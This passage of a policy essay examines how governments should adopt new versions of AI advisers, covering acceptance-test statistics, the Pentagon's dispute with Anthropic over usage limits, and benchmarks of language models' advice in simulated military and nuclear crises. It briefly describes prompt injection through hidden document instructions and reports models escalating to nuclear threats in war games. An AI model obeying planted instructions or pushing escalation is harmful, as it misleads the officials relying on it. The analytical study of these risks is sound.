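|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of reports | 250 | 8 changed (3.2%) | 10 changed (4%) |
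| Threat assessments | 100 | 5 changed (5%) | 6 changed (6%) |
| Ranked options in invented crises | 100 | 10 changed (10%) | 20 changed (20%) |
| Lawful requests that a model might refuse | 50 | 2 changed (4%) | 4 changed (8%) |
| All | 500 | 25 changed (5%) | 40 changed (8%) |

Half of all the changes are in the ranked options. There the new version disagrees with the old one 10 points more than the old one disagrees with itself. The interval runs from about 0.2 to 19.8, so it excludes zero, which the interval for the total did not. This is weak evidence, because with four categories, each carrying a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is nearly one in five.

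The direction of the changes gives firmer evidence. Random changes should go both ways about equally. Suppose that in 16 of the 20 cases the new version put a military option first where the old one had put a diplomatic option, and that the reverse happened in only 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 85 tests. The official approving the new version can then ask whether the ministry wants an adviser that recommends force more readily than the last one.

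The answer might be yes, if experienced planners read the 16 cases and find that the old version had been underrating a real threat. Abbas and colleagues point out that some drift is improvement, and that the statistic is meant to pick out requests that need inspection. The statistic also misses some changes. If both versions put sanctions first but the new one no longer mentions the main risk, the recorded outcome is the same and the drift is zero, so somebody still has to read a sample of the full answers.

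Some failures, such as naming the wrong country as the aggressor, call for a limit of zero. A model that makes no such error in 100 questions could still have a true error rate of about 3 per cent, since a model with that rate would pass the same test about one time in twenty. To lower that upper bound to 0.3 per cent, the ministry would need about 1,000 questions without an error.

### The case for taking each new model

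A pinned model keeps its faults. Suppose the adviser discussed earlier, which overlooks a promising offer of mediation in 10 crises out of 100, handles 20 crises a month. Six months into an 18-month pin, a successor comes out that overlooks only 5 in 100. If the ministry keeps the old version for the remaining year, it will use it in 240 crises and miss about 12 offers that the successor would have caught. Nobody will count these misses against pinning, because nobody will know about them. A bad update, by contrast, gets noticed and blamed on whoever approved it, so officials have a reason to keep the old version longer than they should.

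Security is another reason to take new versions. Attackers can hide instructions in a document, and a model reading it for an analyst may follow them. A developer can add filters around the model, but resistance to this kind of attack depends partly on training, so some improvements come only with new weights. An opponent who finds wording that works on a pinned version can keep using it for as long as the ministry keeps that version. Microsoft patches the software around its hosted models, and it reserves the right to retire a model on shortened notice if it finds a security or compliance problem, whatever upgrade policy the customer has chosen.

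Capability is another reason to take each new version, and it is Hegseth's main concern. In his strategy memo of 9 January, he describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). If an opposing staff plans with this year's models and the Pentagon plans with last year's, the Pentagon could lose more from the gap in capability than from an odd bias in a new version.

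Hegseth openly accepted this risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but in AI the word usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. On that reading, he was saying that the department should tolerate some mismatch in its models' values to get better models sooner.

The argument is strongest in a contest where both sides are improving quickly and each decision is small enough to correct, such as sorting drone footage or writing code. It is weaker for the border analyst, whose ministry will make a few large decisions on advice that nobody can judge right or wrong for years. A newer model may be better at almost everything developers measure and still rank her four options in a way her ministers would not want.

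### What the 30-day rule requires

Hegseth told CDAO, the department's AI office, to set up a schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and he made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that the latest models "must be deployed" in that time, but Hegseth's wording requires only the ability to deploy them. A command could have the new model ready on day 30 and keep using the old one while it finishes testing the new one.

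The surrounding text favors taking new versions. Hegseth also wrote that the department must have the latest models deployed, and he ordered monthly reports on how fast its main AI projects put systems into use. An officer who deliberately kept a year-old model running would have to justify that choice.

In the memo, Hegseth ordered the removal of "blockers" in several areas, including testing, certification and the security approvals that let software run on official networks. He also created a monthly board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. The board could presumably waive an acceptance test required only by department policy, but not one that Congress had written into law. Yet he also told CDAO to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, by early April, and to make them another primary criterion for buying. He was concerned that developers had tuned models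 towards a social ideology. A benchmark for that would test a model's values, and the department could run it on every new version as easily as on the first.

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert for defence contractors, notes that the strategy was one of three memoranda the department issued that day, and that Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January. It was fairly clear that a vendor that took 18 months to get each version onto government networks would be at a disadvantage against one that took a month.

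Deliveries have been slower than the memo envisaged. According to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026), three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available on Azure Government on 9 September. METR, which measures what AI models can do, had published its results for one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. If OpenAI released the model at about that time, government customers waited more than two months for it.

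Acceptance testing need not account for much of a delay like that. In the worked example, the old version answers all 500 questions twice and the new version once, and the computers can finish those 1,500 answers in a day. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each pair of answers, the 40 changed pairs take less than seven hours. Reading all 500 pairs would take 83 hours, about two weeks' work for one person. Writing good questions takes longer, but the ministry does that once and then adds to the set. Most of the remaining delay probably comes from security approval and getting the new version onto the right network.

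### When the host retires a version

An office that never wants to upgrade will still have to, unless it holds the model's weights. Badagi and colleagues put the usual life of a hosted model at 12 to 18 months after general release. On Azure Government, Microsoft stops offering a model to new customers 12 months after its commercial launch and retires it at 18 months. Microsoft writes to customers at least 60 days before retirement and again at least 30 days before.

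A model's lifetime is counted from its commercial launch, so a model that reaches the government cloud three months late has at most 15 months there. The replacement usually arrives in the government cloud about 30 days before the old model retires, and Microsoft extends the old model's life if the overlap would be shorter. Customers can try the replacement on the commercial cloud about 90 days ahead. That is enough time to test it on invented crises, but the early access doesn't help with questions that contain official data.

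On the retirement date, a deployment on either automatic policy moves to another version, if a suitable one exists in the same region. A deployment that opted out stops working, and every request returns an error. An office that chose this strictest form of pinning and missed the retirement emails would find out when the analyst's tool failed. The middle course, upgrading only at expiry, can switch the analyst to an untested adviser on a date when nobody is checking.

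In practice the 18 months are elastic. The Microsoft retirement schedule for Azure Government gives some models much longer.

| OpenAI model | Date of version | Retirement date on Azure Government | Approximate age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 1 October 2026 | 22 months |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 18 months |
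| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 15 May 2027 | 18 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2027 | 30 months |

When the May 2024 version of GPT-4o retired, Microsoft moved customers to GPT-4.1 in regions where it offered a matching service. It lists the same replacement for the November 2024 version, whose retirement date was 1 October 2026. A customer moved automatically that October would have received a model whose version date was already almost 18 months old. The automatic replacement therefore gave an office a different adviser, chosen by the host, that was not close to the newest. If the dates hold, GPT-4.1 will also retire five months after the newer GPT-5.1, probably because it is the replacement for older models.

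Amazon recently changed its rules for retiring models on Bedrock. Models that joined before 7 September 2026 stay for at least 12 months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. For those that joined on or after that date, AWS commits in *Model lifecycle* to a date before which it will not retire the model, and then to a notice period of six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. A ministry would barely have time to test a successor and get it approved in 45 days. AWS notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own calendar, so a customer may rent a model from one company while another sets its retirement date.

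Amazon has applied the rules to its own products too. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reports that Amazon set 14 September 2026 as the last day for its Nova Premier model on Bedrock, and 30 September for two of its other models, which make images and video. Requests to a model fail after its last day unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider.

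### Terms that both sides can accept

People who want to hold versions and people who want new ones disagree more about deadlines than about procedure. Someone who wants to hold can hardly expect to keep a rented model fixed permanently, since hosts retire old versions, and would be unwise to refuse a security fix. Someone who wants speed can accept a two-week test, since a new model that embarrasses the department in its first month will slow down adoption of the next one.

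Running the old and new versions in parallel for a month gives each side most of what it wants. The old version answers the analyst's questions while the new one answers the same questions in the background, and testers compare the two. At 50 questions a day over 20 working days, this produces 1,000 pairs of answers from real work, which would narrow the margin of error on an 8 per cent drift figure from 2.4 points to about 1.7. The new model is on the network and ready within 30 days, as Hegseth asked, and no minister has yet relied on it. Parallel running adds a second set of computing bills and requires both versions to be on the same network at once. On a government cloud with a 30-day overlap, the testers would have to start on the first day.

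An office could use its contract to ask for six months' warning before a model is retired, a period when the old and new versions both run on its own network, a right to return to the old version, and notice of any change to filters or default settings. OMB's procurement memo points agencies towards terms of this kind. A buyer can sometimes pay for extra time. According to AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle*, Amazon sells a period of extended access before some models retire, during which customers should expect higher prices.

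A buyer can also adopt new versions sooner for some work than for other work. An office that drafts routine letters can take every update immediately, because a clumsy letter is easy to fix. An office that prepares intelligence summaries or crisis options would wait until the new version had been tested. Abbas and colleagues would similarly decide where to spend money on stronger models and human checks by considering the consequences of mistakes as well as how often they happen.

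The two sides still have to agree on what happens if the test is unfinished at the deadline. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its underlying model changed until it passed again, with no exceptions for the two riskiest tiers. Hegseth's memo leans towards letting the new version in and finding its faults in use. If both versions run side by side, the old one can stay in use until the testers finish, but only if the contract keeps it available and somebody has the authority to say that the new one is not ready.

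## The case against treating a developer's limits as the risk

Both hedges assume that a company's values can do damage when they influence a government's decisions. In the obvious example, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials objected to two written limits on what the department could do with Claude, a narrower issue than slanted advice. The suggestion that Claude might also hide biases came three days after Hegseth announced the exclusion, in a 2 March 2026 memo by Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer.

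A government can guard against a limit on use more easily than against a leaning in the answers, because it can read the limit before signing and buy elsewhere if the limit rules out something it needs. It could reasonably worry a lot about leanings and very little about declared limits.

### Who decides how the military uses a model

Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January that the department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Under such a clause, the developer cannot forbid a use that the law allows. In practice, the government's lawyers and commanders decide what the law allows, unless a court or Congress overrules them.

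Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, shared Hegseth's view that elected leaders should decide. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he calls it undemocratic for one company to dictate policies beyond what Congress has passed. He said he wanted guardrails, but ones tuned for military work. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he objects to leaving the military's rules "in the hands of one private company".

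The argument does not depend on one's view of the current administration. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares Anthropic's position to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then choosing its missions. Rozenshtein, a law professor who distrusts this administration, also imagines a president in 2029 whose AI supplier refuses to support civil rights enforcement. That president should also be able to drop the supplier.

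Michael also had a practical worry. After the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic called the question routine, but according to Fortune (2026), Michael feared that a guardrail or refusal might stop the software in the next operation and leave American forces at risk. He declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December Michael was outraged by how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States.

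A rule that made a commander call a supplier during an attack would be a bad one. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a say in operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the use Anthropic had asked about. Anthropic also could not have blocked Claude Gov's answers during an operation.

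Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) again accepts the department's right to choose its contractors. Amodei had offered several times to help the department switch from Claude if it wanted a different supplier.

The two sides still describe the limits differently. According to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account reposted on Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions match the general usage policy that Breaking Defense quoted in February. But Judge Lin found that Anthropic had agreed in the negotiations to drop most of its restrictions and had insisted on keeping two. Michael may have meant the general terms, which would be of little use to a weapons maker.

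### The two limits and the reasons for them

Amodei explained the limits in emails to Michael that are now in the court record. The first limit concerned mass surveillance of Americans. He argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law "was not written to address". A model can combine pieces of data that are harmless on their own into a full picture of someone's life, and can do this for millions of people. He also warned that Claude might gather more about Americans than the official using it intended.

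The other limit covered lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet do this reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On 15 January he wrote that the proposals were based on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations.

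But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". This matters to a buyer because a limit based on values might never loosen, whereas one based on reliability should loosen as models improve, and the company can support it with test results that the buyer can check. Better models make Amodei's worry about surveillance more serious, because a more capable model builds a better profile.

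Michael replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. He offered to acknowledge those rules in writing and invited Anthropic to join the department's AI ethics board. He would not put a flat prohibition in the contract, saying the department had to prepare for what China might do. His example was drone swarms that attack a base faster than people can react. Anthropic said the new wording came with "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

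If the two uses are already forbidden, a contract that forbids them again places no new limit on the department today. It would matter only if the rules changed or officials began to read them more loosely. If that happened, Anthropic wanted protection and the Pentagon wanted to keep its freedom. The risk of such a change is greater for weapons, because the restriction Michael cited is the department's own policy, which it can rewrite without Congress.

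In Pirate Wires, Michael also questions Anthropic's motives, accusing the company of leaking the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who dislike Trump. Even if he is right, a buyer cannot tell from that whether Claude can pick targets reliably. The buyer could learn that from independent tests or from a second developer's opinion of its own models.

### Contracts, companies and Congress

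Several outside critics think neither side should set these rules. Rozenshtein argues that Anthropic's refusal cannot constrain the government, because the government will get an unrestricted model from another supplier, and that only a statute would survive a change of supplier or president. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, under what conditions, and what developers must or must not build into them. Daniel Castro also objects to settling surveillance and autonomous weapons through executive pressure or private contract terms, according to a summary by the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026).

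*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains why contracts are a poor way to govern military AI. They bind only the parties that signed them, and the public seldom sees the full text. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects to something the government does usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Prototype agreements, which the four companies signed in 2025, lack even that procedure unless the parties write one in. When a model reaches the military inside another company's platform, the developer may depend on a separate agreement with that company to enforce its limits. A developer can sometimes cancel, but by then the use it objected to has already happened.

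The obvious reply is that Congress has been slow. In late April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that it was far from passing limits on military AI, though advocates hoped to add some to the annual defence bill. Until legislators act, contract terms may be the only new rules available. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* sees purchasing more favourably, as a way for governments to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements before a system exists. That would work if the buyer wanted the limits, but under Hegseth's memo the Pentagon is using its contracts to remove them.

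A statute would also not solve the analyst's problem, because Congress can decide whether a machine may choose a target but can hardly legislate how often a model should recommend sanctions.

In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (October 2026), Toh and Mullins doubt that replacing one company with several does much. They trace the government's dependence on tech companies to decades of outsourcing, in which it gave up its own capacity to build and maintain technology. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, a military targeting platform whose tools include language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Public money helped develop it, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the government. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity, starting with the data systems, and to accept the cost.

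Their criticism applies to both hedges. A government that rents four models still owns none of them, and a pinned model inside Palantir's platform still depends on Palantir. Building more in-house would help with that, but the model would still have leanings, because public employees would make the training choices, and somebody would still have to test the result.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

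Much less is public about the replacements' terms than about Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes excerpts from its contract. Google has not confirmed its terms, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* attributes the key phrase, "any lawful government purpose", to one anonymous source. Axios separately confirmed "all lawful use" with a person familiar with the deal, and Tom's Hardware reports further wording. Little is public about xAI's terms beyond a defence official's confirmation in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

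| Developer | Permitted uses | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Control of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Those its usage policy allows | Prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic cannot see risk scores or block answers |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs and updates its own filters in the cloud |
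| Google (reported) | All lawful uses | Wording against both without "appropriate human oversight and control", but no right to veto lawful operations | Google helps change them at the government's request |
| xAI | All lawful uses | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI claims the same two red lines as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It says the contract refers to current surveillance and weapons rules, so a later change in policy would not loosen it. Tillipman is sceptical because Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could hold the department to, whereas OpenAI's limits mostly point to legal authorities that the government interprets. The word "intentionally" could also exclude surveillance that is a by-product of another task.

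OpenAI seems to have kept more technical control than Anthropic ever had. Its filters run while officials use the model, its engineers can update them, and cleared staff stay involved. If Michael feared a guardrail stopping an answer in the middle of an operation, this arrangement carries more of that risk than Claude Gov did. Tillipman points out that nobody outside knows which provision takes precedence if a filter blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon signed anyway, which suggests it cared most about who has the authority to say no.

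Google's reported terms concede the most to the government. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and had relied on aspirational language. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson defended providing access to the company's commercial models on industry-standard terms as a responsible way to support national security.

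### Choosing suppliers by a trait that should vary

The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight companies supplying AI for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now makes Grok. All eight supply it under the same condition, that it be "for lawful operational use". This condition narrows the range of companies the department can buy from, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the range of advice their models give.

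How much variety a government loses depends on whether the developers that refuse the clause train different kinds of models from those that sign. Suppose ten developers could supply a ministry. Five train models that put force first in 20 per cent of invented crises, and the other five train models that do so in 40 per cent. Two developers picked at random will be of different kinds 56 per cent of the time. If the ministry insists on a clause that four of the five more cautious developers refuse and all the others sign, six remain. Their average rate of putting force first is about 37 per cent, up from 30 per cent for the original ten, and a random pair is mixed only a third of the time. The ministry still has six suppliers, but comparing two of them is much less likely to reveal a difference.

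If refusing the clause is unrelated to how a company trains its models, the ministry loses four suppliers but, on average, none of the variety. The dispute offers little evidence either way, because only one of the four original companies refused. OpenAI says it has the same limits as Anthropic, and a Google spokesperson told Axios that the company opposed both uses without appropriate human oversight. Companies with similar stated values ended up on opposite sides, seemingly because they differed in their willingness to let the government interpret the limits.

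The Pentagon could fairly add that variety matters in its suppliers' answers, and that it gains nothing from four suppliers having four sets of prohibitions. But if the suppliers all adjust their filters whenever the Pentagon asks, their products may end up much alike.

### Whether competition wears safeguards down

The order of events looks as if developers were competing to give in to the Pentagon. Axios reported xAI's acceptance on 23 February, OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, and Google followed in April on terms that were reportedly looser than OpenAI's. In 2018 Google gave up its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after staff protested. Fortune (2026) reports that its leadership held firm when close to 600 employees signed a letter against the new deal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff he expected that at least one rival, probably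 xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", and he hoped that better models would persuade the government to put up with OpenAI's safeguards.

Competition also pushed developers towards stricter limits. Users boycotted OpenAI after its February deal, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Within days OpenAI had added the explicit wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review. Refusal did not ruin Anthropic, which CNBC's interviewer valued at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading.

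Developers lose some of their safeguards mainly where the buyer penalises those safeguards. Under Hegseth's clause, no company can win a contract by offering stricter limits on use, though it can still compete on reliability or on filters that make fewer mistakes. If a buyer asked for documented limits, the same companies would compete differently.

The Pentagon's terms can also become rules for everyone else, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes, because the department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer. In March the General Services Administration proposed a clause for civilian contracts that, as Tillipman describes it, would stop AI systems from refusing requests based on a company's own policies. After months of objections from industry, the agency issued a narrower clause on 28 September. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists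 the clause's main subjects as government data, subcontractors, cybersecurity reporting and the performance of the AI system.

### The government's own test for values

The administration does worry about the values inside models. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must answer truthfully when asked for facts or analysis. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. OMB's memo M-26-04 turned these principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. Agencies must write them into their contracts and collect documents from the vendor, including its acceptable-use policy and a summary of how it trained and tested the model.

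The order allowed exceptions for national-security systems, but the Pentagon has its own rules. A month after OMB's memo, Hegseth ordered objectivity benchmarks and a ban on models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses".

These rules could lead to models with a wider range of outlooks. If most commercial models share a leaning because their developers hire similar people and train on similar text, a rule against that leaning gives companies a reason to build something different. The paperwork also helps any buyer who wants to know what a developer intended.

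It does no harm if the rules make models more alike on factual questions, because two advisers should agree on how many brigades are at the border. But the analyst's ranked options have no correct order to converge on, and a single standard of neutrality would encourage every developer to train towards whatever the government's testers count as neutral. A later administration could define ideology differently and shift all the models in the other direction. Allied governments that buy the same models would get models shaped by the test without having had any say in it, unless the developers keep separate versions for the US government.

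So far officials have talked loosely about bias. Trump called Anthropic "woke" in the post that ordered agencies to drop it, although the dispute was over contract terms. The Pentagon put Grok on classified networks before its objectivity benchmarks were due, and Rozenshtein quotes a critic who says Grok has a "documented history of biased, misleading, antisemitic, and harmful outputs". If the Pentagon published its benchmark questions and each model's answers, buyers could at least see where the remaining suppliers differ.

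## Do models from different developers give different advice?

Researchers outside government have given models from several companies the same crises, counted their answers, and published the results. The models differ most on how much force to recommend, the question the border analyst most needs answered. They give nearly the same answers to some other questions, and they tend to make the same mistakes on exam questions.

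### Experiments on crisis advice

The best-known early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In it, eight invented nations dealt with one another for 14 simulated days, with one language model making every nation's decisions. Each day the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and the researchers scored the choices by severity. They ran five models ten times from each of three starting situations. All five escalated to some degree, often in jumps that were hard to predict. When the game began without an attack, the average score was 20.9 for GPT-3.5, 9.8 for GPT-4, 4.8 for Claude 2 and 4.4 for Llama 2.

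A year later, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as advisers rather than in the role of governments. Researchers from the think tank CSIS and the data company Scale AI put the names of real countries into 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. This produced 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended force much less often than Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama models. But escalation was the only subject on which the models differed by a statistically significant amount.

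The list of options also affected the results. When given three choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly picked the middle one, a threat of force. When given only two, it advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. A ministry comparing suppliers could rank the same model as cautious or aggressive depending on how it wrote the question.

In August 2026 much of the same team published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on nuclear policy, one from each of eight developers. The developers were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and four Chinese companies. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. The team varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model advising a nuclear-armed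 state could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all were threats, since every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of cases. The table shows how many of the 28 possible pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain, and how often a model gave the same answer all five times.

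| Decision | Pairs of models that differed | Questions with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate in a crisis | 27 of 28 | 43% |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 10 of 28 | 65% |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme | 5 of 28 | 63% |
| Whether to pursue nuclear weapons | 0 of 28 | 99% |

This is good evidence that a second supplier can change the advice on using force. But the models at both ends of the range are Chinese, so the spread among the Pentagon's suppliers must be narrower than 15 points. The benchmark doesn't include a model from xAI. The results apply only to the versions tested, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

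A model's position on one subject was a poor predictor of its position on another. Claude was among the least forceful in crises, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini had the highest share of answers choosing no escalation (58 per cent), but also the highest share choosing nuclear use (1.9 per cent). A ministry that wanted one cautious adviser and one bold one therefore couldn't choose them from a single score.

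Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate how much the models would differ in ordinary use. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options on a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed cooperation with conditions every time. Two models that split between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" might write similar memos if allowed to answer freely.

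### The effect of a deadline

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, found that the ranking of the models can change with the type of crisis. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match.

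GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them (one case in six) and lost all four of its games against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Claude escalated to similar peaks with and without a deadline. It threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64 per cent of its games but never launched an all-out nuclear war. Gemini was the least predictable and the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because random accidents in the game made its chosen action more severe.

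If a ministry had compared Claude and GPT-5.2 on slow-moving crises and kept GPT-5.2 to urge restraint, GPT-5.2 might not have done so in a crisis with an ultimatum. Payne ran few games, though, and he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. His models were also playing to win a contest, which is different from advising an official who can ignore them.

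The list of actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. None of the three models chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing. If advisers built on these models behaved the same way, an analyst who consulted all three would see three different lists of options, none of which included a concession.

Other 2026 experiments found the same mixture of different styles and shared habits. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Qwen, found that ChatGPT and Qwen used more cooperative language, while Claude and Grok put more weight on signalling resolve. It treats these as differences of emphasis within a generally cautious outlook. That caution seems unlike the nuclear brinkmanship in Payne's experiment, probably because the two games set the models different tasks.

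The framing of a question can also push every model in the same direction. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play out the dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Budget limits kept Adl and Williams from running the full simulation, and their non-English results are exploratory, so this finding needs confirmation. But it agrees with the nuclear benchmark, where adding sentences about national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear answers significantly for three models and lowered it significantly for none. A second model will therefore probably not correct a slant in the analyst's briefing note.

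### Differences between developers and within one

A government that buys from several developers assumes that differences in advice come from the developer. The experiments give stronger evidence that models differ than that the developer is the cause. In the 2024 war games, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 11 points apart, while GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were only 5 points apart.

Meta's models also differed from each other in the 2025 benchmark. Jensen and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 3.1 model recommended the use of force about 26 points more often than the larger one, which was statistically indistinguishable from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Size probably explains much of the gap between the two Llama models, since the smaller has about a ninth as many weights. A ministry would normally compare flagship models, but in this benchmark a model's developer did not predict its advice.

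The nuclear benchmark cannot show whether advice differs by developer because it includes only one model from each. Its results do weaken the case for sorting models by country. GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, but ERNIE, also from China, chose them least.

Better evidence that companies' decisions matter comes from comparing models before and after the second stage of training, which uses examples and ratings. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested both versions of seven open-weight models from seven developers on paired scenarios about 28 pairs of countries. They trace the models' favouritism towards particular countries to the second stage, not to the text used in the first. This favouritism also depended on language. The model from the French company Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French.

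The 2024 war games also suggest that the second stage of training changes a model's advice. In the situation with no opening attack, GPT-4 chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time before that stage, and the finished model never did. Each company applies its own judgment in the second stage, so a second developer should bring some independent choices about how a model treats countries and the use of force. But each company makes those choices again for its next model, so a ministry would have to measure the difference between two particular versions and repeat the measurement when either one changed.

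### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

People can ask a second model to get advice with different leanings or to catch the first model's mistakes. Correlated errors limit how many mistakes the second model can catch.

Suppose that each model is wrong with probability p. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong with probability p × p. At the other extreme, if they always erred together, both would be wrong with probability p, which is higher by p − p², or p(1 − p). The error correlation r is the fraction of that gap that the two models actually cover, so that

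P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, both models are wrong 1 per cent of the time when r = 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time when r = 0.5. In the earlier example, where each model missed an offer of mediation in 60 per cent of the crises where the other missed one, r was about 0.56.

The table assumes that each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and that they are answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether the neighbour will attack within a month. Two models that are both wrong must therefore give the same answer.

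| Error correlation r | Both wrong | Models disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If the models' mistakes are independent, their agreement reduces the analyst's doubt from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the mistakes are correlated at r = 0.5, her doubt falls only to 6 per cent. Agreement becomes more common as r rises, so the models most likely to agree are the ones whose agreement should reduce her doubt least.

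### How much commercial models share

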